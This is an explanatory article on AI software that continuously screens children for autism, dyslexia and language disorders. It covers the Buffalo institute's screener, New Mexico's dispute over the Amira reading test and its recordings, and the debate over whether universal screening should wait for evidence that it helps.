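# Safeguards for AI that continuously assesses children for developmental and learning needs

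## How software comes to flag a child

Continuous assessment software scores a child repeatedly or continuously from speech, video, schoolwork or records. It is meant to find children who may have a developmental or learning need, such as autism, dyslexia or developmental language disorder (a difference in the brain that makes talking and listening difficult), earlier than parents and teachers do alone. When a score looks worrying, the software issues a flag, which is a notice that the child may have a need and that somebody should check. Some of these tools are already in classrooms, others are only prototypes, and people disagree about the rules that should govern them.

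In most American schools, identifying a child's needs begins with an adult's concern. *Artificial Intelligence to Support Speech-Language Services* (Miller, 2024) describes the usual process: a parent or teacher raises a concern, the school refers the child, specialists evaluate the child, and a child who qualifies receives a plan listing the services to be provided. A child nobody worries about is never referred. The specialists are also scarce. Speech-language pathologists assess and treat problems with speech and language. Fewer than 80,000 of them work in schools, for roughly 3.4 million children who seek their help, according to the University at Buffalo's *Helping Kids Find Their Voice*.

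The National AI Institute for Exceptional Education, a Buffalo-led partnership of universities, is working on both problems with a five-year, $20 million federal grant. Its planned AI Screener would check every child in a class, whether or not an adult had noticed anything. The institute has published how parts of the screener work, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

### From recording to flag

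Picture a five-year-old who speaks little in class and loses the thread of long sentences. Her teacher has put this down to shyness.

In the institute's design, the first step is to record video and audio of ordinary classroom life. Software analyses the recordings on a local computer (an "edge" device) instead of sending them to a remote data centre. In *Automatic Screening for Children with Speech Disorder using Automatic Speech Recognition*, a paper from the institute, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the choice: children's speech is highly sensitive, cloud services are hard to control, and computing on encrypted data takes too many resources. But models have to be shrunk to fit a local computer's limited memory, which can make them less accurate or slower. Liu and colleagues knew of no single speech model that was fast, accurate and light enough for the job.

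The girl might instead take AutoRSR, a sentence-recall test that is the furthest along of the Screener's parts. She would put on headphones and repeat 16 recorded sentences word for word, which takes less than 15 minutes.

The software then extracts measures, the countable features of speech that a specialist would otherwise note by hand. An experienced pathologist needs seven or eight minutes to transcribe and annotate one minute of talk. Automating this work depends on speech recognition, which is much less accurate with children than with adults. Liu and colleagues tested a small version of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, and found that it got about 3% of words wrong in a standard collection of adult speech and 16% to 18% wrong in two collections of children's speech. Retraining a larger version on one of the children's collections cut its error rate there from 17% to 5%, but raised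 its error rate on the other from 17% to 20%.

Speech recognisers also tend to remove errors and stumbles from transcripts, and these are the evidence that matters here. Miller gave the made-up example of a child who says "the pictures was coloured" and stumbles before reaching the last word. A transcript that corrected the grammar and left out the stumble would make that child look fine. The institute met the same problem in handwriting. Dinki (2026) reported in *AI institute shows NSF, IES how it's building education tools* that an early model corrected children's spelling and erased their faint strokes.

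Even with an exact transcript, someone has to decide what to count. Miller's group expects "stalls" (repeated words, "um", silent pauses) to be more common among children at risk of developmental language disorder. Revisions, where a child goes back and repairs a sentence, have been associated with stronger grammar in earlier research. A measure that counted both as hesitation would make it harder to tell at-risk children from those with stronger grammar. This is still a hypothesis, and the AutoRSR score does not depend on it.

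To produce that score, the software compares what the girl said with the sentence she heard, counts the words she added, dropped or changed, and converts the count into points. A pathologist can retrace every step, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose an existing clinical test. They note that rival systems with claimed accuracy above 95% are either black boxes or lack sufficient scientific explanation.

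Software flags a child when the child's score is above a threshold that somebody has set, or below it for measures such as sentence recall, where more points mean better recall. Choosing the threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. A lenient threshold catches more children with a real need but also flags more without one, and a strict threshold does the reverse. *New AI-Powered Sensors Could Tell Teachers What's Really Going on With Students* (Will, 2023) describes a simple threshold in a Michigan State University project that clips sensors to preschoolers' shirts. A teacher could ask for an alert whenever a particular child had played alone for more than two minutes. The alert could be a false alarm, since the child might just be putting away a backpack.

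### From flag to support

In the institute's design, software picks out short clips of classroom video and audio, and a speech-language pathologist reviews them and decides which children should be evaluated further. This saves her from watching hours of footage. But because she sees only the clips the software selected, she can dismiss a false alarm but has little chance of noticing a child the software missed.

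Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different conclusion. Automation bias threatens such review. It is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to correct it.

Even if the pathologist agrees that the girl needs a closer look, she still has no diagnosis. Screening is a quick check that identifies which children specialists should evaluate further. In a full evaluation, qualified people decide whether a child has the condition or need, and their decision is the standard for judging flags. Coffey (2025), in *Researchers Turn to AI to Help Diagnose Children's Speech Disorders*, reported that the institute's director, Venu Govindaraju, said the technology would never make its own diagnoses and that a licensed professional would make the final decision.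 Yet the article's headline uses the word "diagnose". Confusing screening with diagnosis is common, and it matters to a parent who reads that software has found something.

Evaluation is often the bottleneck. *Children can wait months for autism screening* (Stephen, 2026) describes a University of Rochester programme that shortened the wait by evaluating children for autism in the city's schools, until federal money ran out. A screening tool adds children to the queue without adding staff to evaluate them.

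The last step is support. If the evaluation finds that the girl qualifies, federal law entitles her to an Individualized Education Program, a written plan of services. The University at Buffalo acknowledges that in some districts children with such a plan still go without treatment because there are too few speech-language pathologists. Without more capacity to provide support, flagging a child early only puts her on a waiting list sooner. The National AI Institute for Exceptional Education's *Scaling Speech and Language Support with AI* describes the institute's response, a second product called the AI Orchestrator, as a system to recommend teaching methods for each child and track the results.

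### The vocabulary of mistakes

Marisha Speights, who now builds a speech-analysis system at Northwestern University, told Coffey how she came to distrust the standard tests. They had worked well in preschools for affluent families in Nashville. In poorer preschools in Jackson, Mississippi, they marked children as at risk who seemed to her to have no problem, and passed others she was worried about. Flagging a child who does not have the need is a false positive, or false alarm. Failing to flag a child who does have it is a false negative, or missed child.

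Sensitivity is the share of children with a given need whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of children without the need whom it does not flag. The parent of a flagged child wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who have the need, and a developer can report sensitivity and specificity without giving it.

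Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all assessed children who have the need. Members of the National AI Institute for Exceptional Education put developmental language disorder at about 7% of kindergartners, or two in every classroom. Nearly all the children the software scores therefore don't have the disorder, and even a modest error rate among them can produce more false flags than true ones. Accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about most of the class.

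### What the institute has built and what it reports

AutoRSR has the best-documented results. Liu and colleagues ran it on 948 recordings that human scorers had already marked, and its pass-or-fail result matched theirs 90.4% of the time. In all but one of the roughly ninety disagreements, the software failed a recording that the humans had passed. Its scores were also three points lower on average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to transcription errors and to the human habit of guessing a mumbled word from context. Erring in this direction is safer for a screening tool, and they argue that missing a child is the worse mistake, but someone still has to deal with the extra flags.

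The 90.4% measures agreement with people scoring the same test, and a child can fail a sentence-recall test without having a disorder. Nealon (2025), in *AI to screen for language and speech disorders among children*, reports a looser version from the institute's scientific director, Jinjun Xiong: "roughly 90% as accurate as humans". Neither figure measures how often a full evaluation would confirm the flag.

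The institute's other headline figure comes from monitoring that was closer to continuous assessment. Dinki reported in May 2026 that one of the institute's tools had passively monitored 100 children in childcare centres over three months and was 90% accurate at identifying those at risk of a language delay. The report gives no sensitivity, specificity or base rate, so the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the tool is very useful or nearly useless.

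Much of the rest is still being validated. For InkSight, a screener for dyslexia and dysgraphia (a difficulty with writing), the institute has collected more than 2,000 handwriting samples, and field tests in schools near Buffalo were to follow within the year. The Grand Island school district, also near Buffalo, planned to offer AutoRSR to about 200 kindergartners in 2026. Parents there would receive a private report that they could share with a teacher or paediatrician, and the system would not save voice recordings without permission. When Nealon wrote, a larger trial of the Screener and Orchestrator, in some 80 classrooms with 480 students, was planned but had no date.

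The University at Buffalo says its scientists hope the complete Screener will analyse a live classroom and pick out children for follow-up. SRI's *Opening the Classroom Door* (2025), a report on AI in early-childhood classrooms, lists obstacles that apply directly to such a tool: interpreting video as well as transcripts, recognising speech in these classrooms, and protecting privacy while video is streaming.

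### Other kinds of tool

Reading software records a child reading or answering aloud and scores the result. One example is EarlyBird, a dyslexia screener in which a cartoon robot holds out a microphone (THE Journal, 2022). Another is Amira, which *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (Casap) defends against its critics in New Mexico. Tablet and eye-tracking tests for autism show a child short films or games and measure gaze, expression or movement. Researchers are extending these digital tests. *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) presents one that identified autism in children who also have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) describes another that gauges from video how well a child imitates body movements. Risk models use the visits and diagnoses in health records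 to estimate which children are likely to receive a particular diagnosis later. School early-warning systems use attendance, marks and disciplinary records, usually to predict who will fall behind or drop out.

Student safety monitoring software scans pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. Its purpose is different from assessing developmental and learning needs, but it is useful as evidence because schools use it so widely.

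### When assessment never stops

The sentence-recall test takes a quarter of an hour, on a day the school has chosen. Continuous assessment has no such limits, which helps measurement because a child who freezes in front of a headset may chat freely while playing with building blocks. Subir Biswas, one of the Michigan State researchers, told Will that a single conversation reveals little but that over time "a pattern will emerge".

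Repeated assessment also creates more chances for false alarms. If software scores a child every week and any bad week can trigger a flag, a child without any need risks a false alarm every week, rather than once as with a single test. Developers can reduce this risk by averaging scores over long periods, but flags then take longer to appear. Over months and years, a tool's accuracy can also drift, meaning that it changes because the children, their circumstances or the software have changed.

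Continuous assessment also accumulates data. Sixteen recited sentences reveal very little about a family, but a term of classroom audio contains whatever the child said, along with what her friends and teacher said. Recording on this scale is already practical. LENA's *One in Five Children in Child Care Spends Most of the Day* uses day-long audio from 15,820 children to study how much conversation they have. Retention, meaning how long recordings, scores and flags are kept and by whom, therefore matters a great deal for continuous assessment, though it hardly matters for a test that saves nothing.

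Continuous assessment also removes the obvious moment to ask parents and children for their agreement. A scheduled test gives the school an occasion to write home. Grand Island's plan was opt-in, meaning that nothing happens until a parent agrees; under opt-out, assessment goes ahead unless a parent objects. The tester can also seek the child's assent, which is her own agreement alongside her parent's legal permission, and a five-year-old can at least refuse the headphones. When sensors run all year, a form in September may be the only time the school asks, and one family's refusal is hard to honour if a microphone covers the whole room. The Michigan State team decided against recording audio or video partly to improve its chances of getting parents' permission.

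There are four positions on how to govern such software. Some people would screen every child early and often, because paediatricians have recommended routine developmental checks for 25 years and most children in New York still miss them, as Carr (2026) reported in *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays*. Others want proof of benefit before wide use. Their case is stronger because fewer than 10% of AI tools in classrooms have been independently validated, according to an estimate in a Boston University announcement (2026). Those who put the family first would let the software assess a child only after a parent gives permission. Opponents of continuous monitoring would not allow it for any child, however accurate it becomes and whoever agrees to it.

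## New Mexico's dispute over a reading test that records children's voices

In August 2025 New Mexico began requiring public schools to test their youngest pupils with Amira, the reading software that Casap defends. A year later parents were petitioning against it, two superintendents had suspended it, and 35 state legislators wanted schools to get parents' consent before collecting children's data.

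New Mexico had good reasons to test reading early. Its fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the country, and since 2018 a court order has required the state to do better by its most underserved pupils. The state came to use Amira partly because Istation, whose keyboard-based test its schools had been using, merged with Amira Learning in June 2024. The education secretary's memorandum, *School Year 2025–2026 Assessment & Accountability Program Requirements* (Padilla, 2025), set out the new testing requirements in April 2025. The education department issued its guidance on AI in schools a few weeks later.

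In the test, a child reads aloud from a screen while the software records. The software compares the recording with the passage and marks the words the child got wrong. According to Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual SY2526*, one sitting of about 20 minutes measures the child's reading and screens for dyslexia, which the state requires for every first grader.

*AI in K-12 Education*, a brief by Ortiz (2026) for the legislature's education committee, reports that every child from kindergarten to second grade takes the test three times a year, and that those who aren't yet proficient take it monthly. The department also recommends half an hour of tutoring on Amira each week for children who need help with reading. Jones, reporting for The Paper in August 2026, found that Albuquerque, the largest district, had extended the software to weekly recordings of third graders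 and of four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten. Three tests a year is ordinary school testing, but monthly tests and weekly recordings are continuous assessment, and under the state's schedule the weakest readers are assessed most often.

### How the dispute unfolded

Ortiz presented her brief on 27 May 2026. She wrote that it was unclear how the department had vetted Amira or whom it had consulted, and that the state appeared to have no formal way to check whether such a tool was achieving its purpose. The state had no purchasing standards for AI tools and no student privacy rules specific to AI, and its guidance was optional. News From The States quoted that guidance on the importance of human oversight, while *Amira ISIP*, Amira Learning's page for New Mexico schools, advertises that AI scores and supervises the test.

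On 15 July Lynn Vasquez of the education department and Mark Angel, the company's chief executive, defended the software before legislators. Two weeks later districts began to stop using it. Robbins (2026) reported in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* that Santa Fe's superintendent paused Amira on 30 July, with a test that makes no voice recordings as the fallback. Los Alamos switched to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person. Its superintendent, Jennifer Guy, wrote to the department that she couldn't fully answer families' questions about where the recordings were, how long the company kept them and who could listen to them.

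The department responded on 4 August with a memo allowing districts to give the test on paper or apply for a waiver to use a different one. Albuquerque kept Amira, and on 19 August opponents brought its school board nearly 800 signatures calling for an immediate halt. They objected to the collection of biometric data, to possible bias against children whose first language isn't English, and to an opt-out form that did not mention AI. The district then told parents that the company had deleted all recordings from the previous school year and earlier, that a certificate confirmed the deletion, and that recordings from the assessment would now be kept for no more than 48 hours. Las Cruces obtained written confirmation of a similar deletion, but Willis (2026) reported in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future* that board members had moved on to asking whether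 the test was reliable. By 26 August, Albuquerque was also promising to record less, according to KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026).

The 35 legislators, from both parties, wrote to the education secretary in the last week of August. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) quotes their complaint that Amira had collected thousands of recordings while many parents "remained completely unaware". The legislators asked the department to require parental consent in future, except in extenuating circumstances. They also raised concerns about "model drift", meaning that the software's behaviour could change as the company trained it on new data. Angel replied on 28 August, and *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reported that the company disputed the concerns about drift and student data.

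By 1 September, 18 of the state's 89 districts and 100 charter schools had chosen other tests, among them Santa Fe, Farmington and Roswell. The department said it welcomed the legislature's help with safeguards and was taking proposals for future reading and mathematics tests. In the autumn it proposed a student privacy rule. Willis (2026) reported on 2 November, in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, that the rule would permit some training of AI on student data and would not apply to existing contracts with vendors. The rule would therefore not cover the contract that started the dispute unless the state renegotiated it.

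### Who controls the recordings

Ortiz had answered one of Guy's questions in May. The company stored children's audio, with identifying details removed, until the state contract ended, though a district could ask the company to delete it sooner.

Amira Learning's leaflet for parents, *What Makes Amira's AI Responsible?*, states that districts control the data. MeriTalk SLG found the same in the company's privacy policy, which lets districts decide how long recordings are kept. Districts do seem to have formal control, and the company deleted recordings when Albuquerque and Las Cruces pressed it. But a superintendent who can't tell parents where the recordings are has little practical control over them. The default for how long recordings are kept mattered more than the right to change it, and the state has since changed that default. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) cites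 a local television report that the company will now delete recordings every month unless a district requests otherwise. Districts can also choose daily or weekly deletion, or choose not to save recordings.

The argument over training is harder to settle because the company's assurances are narrower than the parents' question. The leaflet says that student data never goes to public AI platforms and never trains another company's models. In the letter, Angel promises that the company will not sell student data or use New Mexico recordings to build products for anyone else. Neither promise rules out using the recordings to train Amira itself, which is what parents had asked about. The privacy policy allows the company to use information from students to improve its services. Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026), a paper defending the software's fairness, describes a training collection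 of more than 100,000 hours of children's speech from classroom assessments in districts nationwide.

One argument for this kind of training is that a company needs recordings of children with accents to score them correctly. A district that deletes everything within 48 hours protects its pupils but also withholds recordings that might help correct mistakes about them. In 2025, nobody asked parents whether that trade-off was a good one. Deleting a recording later does not undo any training already done with it.

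The two sides also disagree about how to classify the recordings. Guy called a child's voice "effectively biometric data". The company says it never makes voiceprints, which are mathematical templates for identifying a speaker, and the department also says the recordings are not voiceprints. Both sides can be right, because a recording is not itself a voiceprint, but anyone who has a recording could make a voiceprint from it. Protection therefore depends on the company keeping its promise not to make voiceprints and on the recordings being deleted.

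According to the company's leaflet, federal privacy law lets school districts authorise a provider such as Amira. Stephanie Telles, an Albuquerque city councillor with a child in elementary school, worries that this could let developers collect recordings without parents' consent, use them for commercial training and perhaps get around local protections for immigrant families. The August memo left the choice of test to districts, so it didn't resolve the issue of consent. Sally DeRadke, the mother of a second grader in Albuquerque, told Robbins that the software had collected her child's biometric data for a year without her knowledge. She supports early testing for delays and learning differences and wants her child assessed, but not by AI. The state offers a paper version, and campaigners have been urging parents to ask for it. Ifeoma Ozoma, a Santa Fe parent, ran an opt-out campaign, and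 The Maybe's *Meet the Mom Winning Against AI in Schools w/ Ifeoma Ozoma* describes her as working to get the software banned outright.

### Accents, speech disorders and the claim of human-level scoring

Districts paused the test over privacy concerns, but teachers had already raised a different problem. Some told the Albuquerque Journal that Amira's scores didn't match what their pupils could do, especially when a child had a foreign accent or a speech disorder. Government Technology's *New Mexico Education Committee Recommends AI Oversight Body* contrasts these reports with official data showing that the software scores as accurately as people do. The teachers' accounts are anecdotes, with no count of how often the problem occurs. The official figure, which Ortiz gives as 96% agreement with human raters, needs some explanation.

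Amira Learning's most detailed evidence comes from a study in seven Texas schools in spring 2026. Human scorers marked 1,827 readings, about 302,000 words in total, and the software agreed with them on 96.9% of the words. The company presents the study as independent, but its staff ran it with the district and its chief AI scientist reviewed the results.

High agreement on words is also easy to reach, since most children read most words correctly. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two scorers would reach by chance, averaged about 0.70 in the same study, where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually call that substantial agreement. But the 96.9% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because combined with that kappa it implies that chance alone would produce agreement on roughly nine words in ten.

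The software agreed with humans 97.2% of the time for native English speakers and 95.8% for other children. The company dismisses the gap as noise, but the disagreement rate was 50% higher for children with another first language (4.2% against 2.8%). In separate results by grade, the software agreed with humans slightly more often for English learners than for other pupils in kindergarten and second grade, but less often in first grade (91% against 94%). New Mexico requires the dyslexia screen in first grade, and the company's commentary does not discuss the result for that year.

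The differences are small, and none of this evidence proves serious bias. The company took the problem seriously in its design. It gave extra weight to Black pupils and English learners in its training data, and it told the people who labelled that data not to count a stable speech pattern, such as a young child's "w" for "r", as a reading mistake. It also concedes that the software does not completely discount an accent that is indistinguishable from a reading error, which is the situation the teachers described. Results by first language can't settle the complaint about speech disorders, because these affect children of every language.

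The company says that when a score looks wrong, the cause is almost always a noisy room, a badly placed microphone, or a pupil using the wrong login. It may well be right that the scoring model is not at fault, but the child still gets a low score. The software marks poor-quality sessions for a teacher to review. Accuracy therefore depends on teachers having time for the review, yet the company sells the test partly on the promise that teachers need not score or supervise it.

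By the company's account, a Georgia review ranked Amira first among the screeners it considered, and Oklahoma's evaluators gave it 266 points against 202 for DIBELS, the test Los Alamos switched to. Casap adds that the alternative to software is often a teacher's impression. Casap, who grew up with an Argentine mother and learned English at school, remembers adults sorting English learners by gut feeling, with no record for anyone to check. This is a fair reason not to assume that human judgement is neutral. But a paper test or a teacher-led one such as DIBELS also leaves a record, so keeping a record doesn't require recording children's voices.

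If the scoring model drifts, as the legislators worry it might, these figures may no longer hold. Collecting recordings does not change the model, but retraining it on them can. The department answered that Amira's test is not a chatbot or a generative system and makes no instructional decisions. That does not address drift, because a model that only marks words right or wrong can also change when its maker updates it. The company gives a better answer in its paper, which reports that the company tests every new version for accuracy across groups of children and investigates any decline. This is the right kind of check, but the company currently performs it on its own product, and Ortiz found no state process that would repeat it.

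### The fall in flags from 45% to 16.7%

Casap's strongest evidence comes from the department's presentation to legislators on 15 July. In its first year, Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the previous screener. Casap concludes that nearly half the state's six-year-olds had been wrongly labelled, often because English wasn't their first language, and that Amira has reduced false positives.

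A flag rate measures how many children a test flags but does not identify which of them have dyslexia. Specialists can count false positives only by fully evaluating children the test flagged, and missed children only by evaluating some it did not flag. Casap cites no such evaluations for either test. Without them, inferring fewer false positives from fewer flags requires an outside estimate of how many children have dyslexia.

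Casap notes that Amira's 16.7% is in line with national estimates. If 167 of every 1,000 first graders have dyslexia, at least 283 of the earlier test's 450 flags were false. Amira flagged only 167 children, so it can't have produced more than 167 false flags. On that assumption, false alarms did fall, though Casap's "nearly half" is still too high, since some of the 450 could have had dyslexia. But the same reasoning would favor almost any test that flagged fewer children. The table gives invented results that all fit the reported flag rates.

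| Per 1,000 first graders, 167 with dyslexia | Flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test, if it caught 150 | 450 | 150 | 300 | 17 |
| Amira, if it caught 140 | 167 | 140 | 27 | 27 |
| Amira, if it caught 60 | 167 | 60 | 107 | 107 |
| Drawing lots | 167 | 28 | 139 | 139 |

Picking one child in six at random would more than halve the false alarms, but it would miss most of the children who need help. If Amira resembles the second row, it is a large improvement. If it resembles the third, the state has fewer false alarms but misses more children who need help, and their families have no reason to complain because nobody has alerted them. A flag rate that matches the national estimate doesn't show which row applies, because a stricter threshold will bring almost any test's flag rate down to a chosen figure.

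The size of the drop in flagged children depends heavily on how a flag is defined. In its own paper, the company counts children who scored below the 20th percentile at mid-year, a sign of reading difficulty in general. Among New Mexico's English learners, that share fell from 54% under the old test to 40% under Amira, and among other pupils it fell from 29% to 24%. Both drops are far smaller than the one Casap reports. The company argues that if the software misheard English learners, more of them would have landed in the bottom group after the switch, and the gap between them and their classmates would have widened rather than narrowed, as it did. This is reasonable evidence that Amira treats English learners no worse than the old keyboard test did, but it can't show that either test identifies the right children.

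Even that comparison has weaknesses. The company says that the test changed and the student population did not, but its table of proficiency rates covers 79,851 pupils in the earlier year and 59,075 in the later one. It also acknowledges that it is still adjusting how scores translate into grade levels, which could change the proportion of children it counts as proficient. Albuquerque officials point to the district's highest first- and second-grade reading scores since at least 2021, with 34% and 39% of pupils proficient. Those scores also come from the year the test changed, so better reading, an easier test or both could explain them.

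Casap's defence is also awkward for the company, because the keyboard test that supposedly mislabelled so many six-year-olds was Istation's, and Istation is now part of Amira Learning. *Early Identification of the Risk of Dyslexia*, on Amira Learning's website, still promotes research finding that Istation's measures give meaningful early signs of dyslexia risk.

To find out which row of the table applies to it, the state would need to have specialists evaluate a random sample of first graders, some flagged and some not, without seeing the software's results. The department says it will judge proposals for its next reading tests on technical quality and privacy, among other things, and it could ask every bidder for such a study.

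## The case for screening every child early, and the case for proof of benefit first

A study of that kind would show New Mexico whether its software flags the right children, but not whether being flagged helps them read or speak better. Organisations of paediatricians and speech-language specialists generally think doctors and schools should screen every child without waiting for evidence of that benefit. The committees that advise on screening in the United States and Britain want the evidence first. Both sides formed their views while arguing about parent questionnaires, mostly for autism, and most of the good evidence still comes from that kind of screening.

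### Children whom nobody has noticed

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends a general developmental check at 9, 18 and 30 months, and autism screening for every child at 18 and 24 months. Many children seem to miss these. Carr reported that in the latest federal survey, just over 36% of parents of young children, and about 28% in New York, said they had filled in a developmental questionnaire in the past year. Some parents forget doing so, and in a 2020 study nearly two-thirds of paediatricians said they did at least some screening. But Carr describes Valerie Gregory, a mother in Syracuse who took her son to the doctor regularly and first saw such a questionnaire at a playgroup. It took less than 20 minutes. Her son turned out to be behind on walking and far behind on speech, and she credits the therapy that followed for his much stronger start at school.

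The delay is easiest to measure for autism. In *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues examined the records of eight-year-olds at 16 American sites in 2022. They found that one child in 31 had autism and that the median age at first diagnosis was 47 months. Clinicians can identify autism accurately by 24 months, according to *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences* (Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Duke University team that is developing software to identify autism. If so, the typical child is diagnosed almost two years after a specialist could have made the diagnosis. The true delay is probably longer, because a median among eight-year-olds leaves out children diagnosed at nine or later.

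Autism diagnosis varies widely by place. The median age at diagnosis was 36 months at the Californian site and 69.5 months in Laredo, Texas, and the Californian site recorded more than five times as many autistic children per thousand. Emovon and colleagues think access to services probably explains the difference in age. Early identification is improving even without AI. Children born in 2018 were 1.7 times as likely as those born in 2014 to have an autism diagnosis or a place in special education for autism by 48 months.

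Supporters of universal screening also argue that relying on adults' impressions misses whole groups of children. Before 2016 the recorded rate of autism was highest among white children, which suggested that doctors and schools were overlooking others. By 2022 white children had the lowest rate of any group. Even so, adults may still be overlooking Black autistic children whose needs are less obvious. Among autistic eight-year-olds whose cognitive ability was on record, Shaw and colleagues found that 53% of the Black children had an intellectual disability, compared with 33% of the white children, though there could be other explanations for this gap. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* (Arslan and Gül, 2026) also cites evidence that clinicians systematically under-detect autism in girls.

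Questionnaires only partly solve this problem, because a parent has to understand and answer them, and the parent's literacy, language and education can affect the result. The Duke team's alternative is a model that uses a child's health record to estimate the likelihood of autism and updates the estimate as new information arrives. This makes the assessment continuous, and parents don't have to answer anything. Researchers usually rate such models by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who is later diagnosed than to one who is not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Emovon and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 at 30 days old, which they consider comparable to a questionnaire at 18 to 24 months, and 0.80 by 18 months.

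The argument that delay harms children rests on the idea that young brains adapt more easily. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* cites a study of 131 children diagnosed between the ages of about one and five. Those diagnosed before two and a half were three times as likely as those diagnosed later to improve substantially in their core social symptoms over the next one or two years.

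Supporters also have a good answer to the worry about false alarms, which is that a child whom a questionnaire wrongly flags for autism often needs help with something else. In *Universal Autism Screening in Early Learning Programs*, Dumont-Mathieu, Barton and colleagues (2026) screened 99% of the families they approached, and 93% of those whose children screened positive took the recommended next steps. Only 31% of the children who went on to an evaluation received an autism classification, but all the evaluated children were eligible for early-intervention services. The usual accuracy figures for autism therefore look too pessimistic if the aim is to find children who need any kind of help.

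### Why the screening committees want more

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel of volunteer experts. If it gives a service an A or B grade, most American insurers must cover that service at no cost to the patient. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes the panel's central question as whether a service does "more good than harm for people without symptoms". A test can find every affected child and still fail by that standard, because the children might have come to a doctor's attention soon anyway, caught up on their own, or gained nothing from the help on offer.

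The USPSTF's *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016) gives autism screening at 18 to 30 months an "I" grade, meaning that the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. The panel accepted that existing questionnaires can detect autism, but objected that no study had followed children found through screening to see how they fared. Its *Speech and Language Delay and Disorders in Children* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about screening for speech and language delay in children aged five or under. The panel found no study of whether this screening improves school performance, daily functioning or quality of life.

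Many toddlers with speech and language delay recover without treatment. One review that the panel relied on put the share at about 60% of children who are late only in speaking, and 25% of those who are late in both speaking and understanding. Most screening tools can't distinguish a late talker who will catch up from a child with a lasting disorder. If a programme flags and treats both, many of the children will improve, and the programme will look effective even if the treatment did nothing.

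Both statements apply only to children about whom no parent or clinician has raised a concern. The panel wants doctors to act promptly when a parent is worried. But classroom software is supposed to find unnoticed children, such as the quiet five-year-old whose teacher thinks she is shy, so its makers have to answer the panel's question.

An "I" statement does not advise against screening, though many people have read it that way. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association joined paediatricians and autism advocates in urging the panel to revise its 2015 draft statement on autism, according to AudiologyOnline's *ASHA Calls for Continued Universal Screening of Toddlers for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2015). Commenters on the 2023 speech and language draft feared that it would discourage doctors from screening and so widen existing gaps in care. Experts quoted in Healio's *USPSTF* (2024)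 said federal funders should make the missing research a priority.

Britain's position is stricter, because the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) does not recommend a programme until the evidence meets its criteria. One criterion is evidence that helping people before they have symptoms leads to better outcomes than usual care. The UK NSC's *A review of screening for autism spectrum disorders in pre-school children* (2023) concluded that autism screening did not meet this criterion. The reviewers were also unsure how long early diagnoses last. In five studies of children found through screening, between 72% and 100% kept their diagnosis, but none of the studies followed the children for more than two years. In the year to March 2023 the UK NSC archived the topic, so it no longer routinely reviews autism screening. The UK NSC's *Autism* says the committee does not recommend screening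 because no test is good enough for the general population and nobody knows whether screening improves long-term outcomes.

The UK NSC doesn't recommend screening for speech and language delay either, but its *Speech & language delay* rests on a 2005 review, and it had expected to finish a new one by 2022. A review that old is of little use for assessing today's software. The American panel's newer review gives better grounds for caution. Canada's equivalent panel goes further than both and recommends against using standardised tools to screen children aged one to four when nobody has concerns about their development.

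An updated American recommendation on autism screening may take some time. The Task Force published its plan for the update in June 2021. After cancelled meetings, firings and staff losses, it considered no recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026. When it met again, with eight new members, it considered three draft recommendations, none of them on autism.

The Task Force judged the harms of autism screening and behavioural treatment to be small at most. Supporters of early screening can therefore fairly ask why children should have to wait for trials, and their argument is hard to dismiss when the screening is a questionnaire that takes five to ten minutes.

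The argument is weaker for continuous assessment because the panel judged a short form, and its conclusion about harms can't be assumed to apply to months of classroom recording.

### Whether earlier help improves children's lives

Screening benefits a child only if it identifies her sooner than her parents or teachers would have, she then gets an evaluation and support sooner, and the support works better because it started earlier. Trials of treatment can test only the last of these conditions, and only if the children in them resemble those whom screening finds.

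The treatment evidence for autism is fairly encouraging. The USPSTF found 26 randomised trials of early behavioural and developmental programmes. Four of them measured how intensive programmes delivered by trained clinicians affected thinking and language. In three of the four, including the largest, with 294 children, the programmes raised cognitive scores by 11 to 16 points more than the alternatives. That is a large effect, since a child who scores 15 points below average on such a scale is near the 16th percentile. The fourth found no difference, but it compared two ways of delivering the same programme. In twelve trials, play-based programmes improved some measures of interaction but not others, and parent-delivered programmes had inconsistent or negative results. Most of the 26 trials enrolled only 20 to 40 children.

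All the children in these trials already had a diagnosis, and many came from specialist autism programmes. Children found through screening are likely to be younger, which might help them gain more from treatment, and to have milder symptoms, which might leave them less room to improve. The British reviewers found only four studies of children identified through screening. In the largest, with 89 children, treatment reduced the severity of autism and the effect lasted two years, but one research site had included children whom doctors had referred in the usual way. The other three found no evidence of improvement, but studies this small could easily miss a real benefit, so it remains uncertain whether treatment helps children found through screening.

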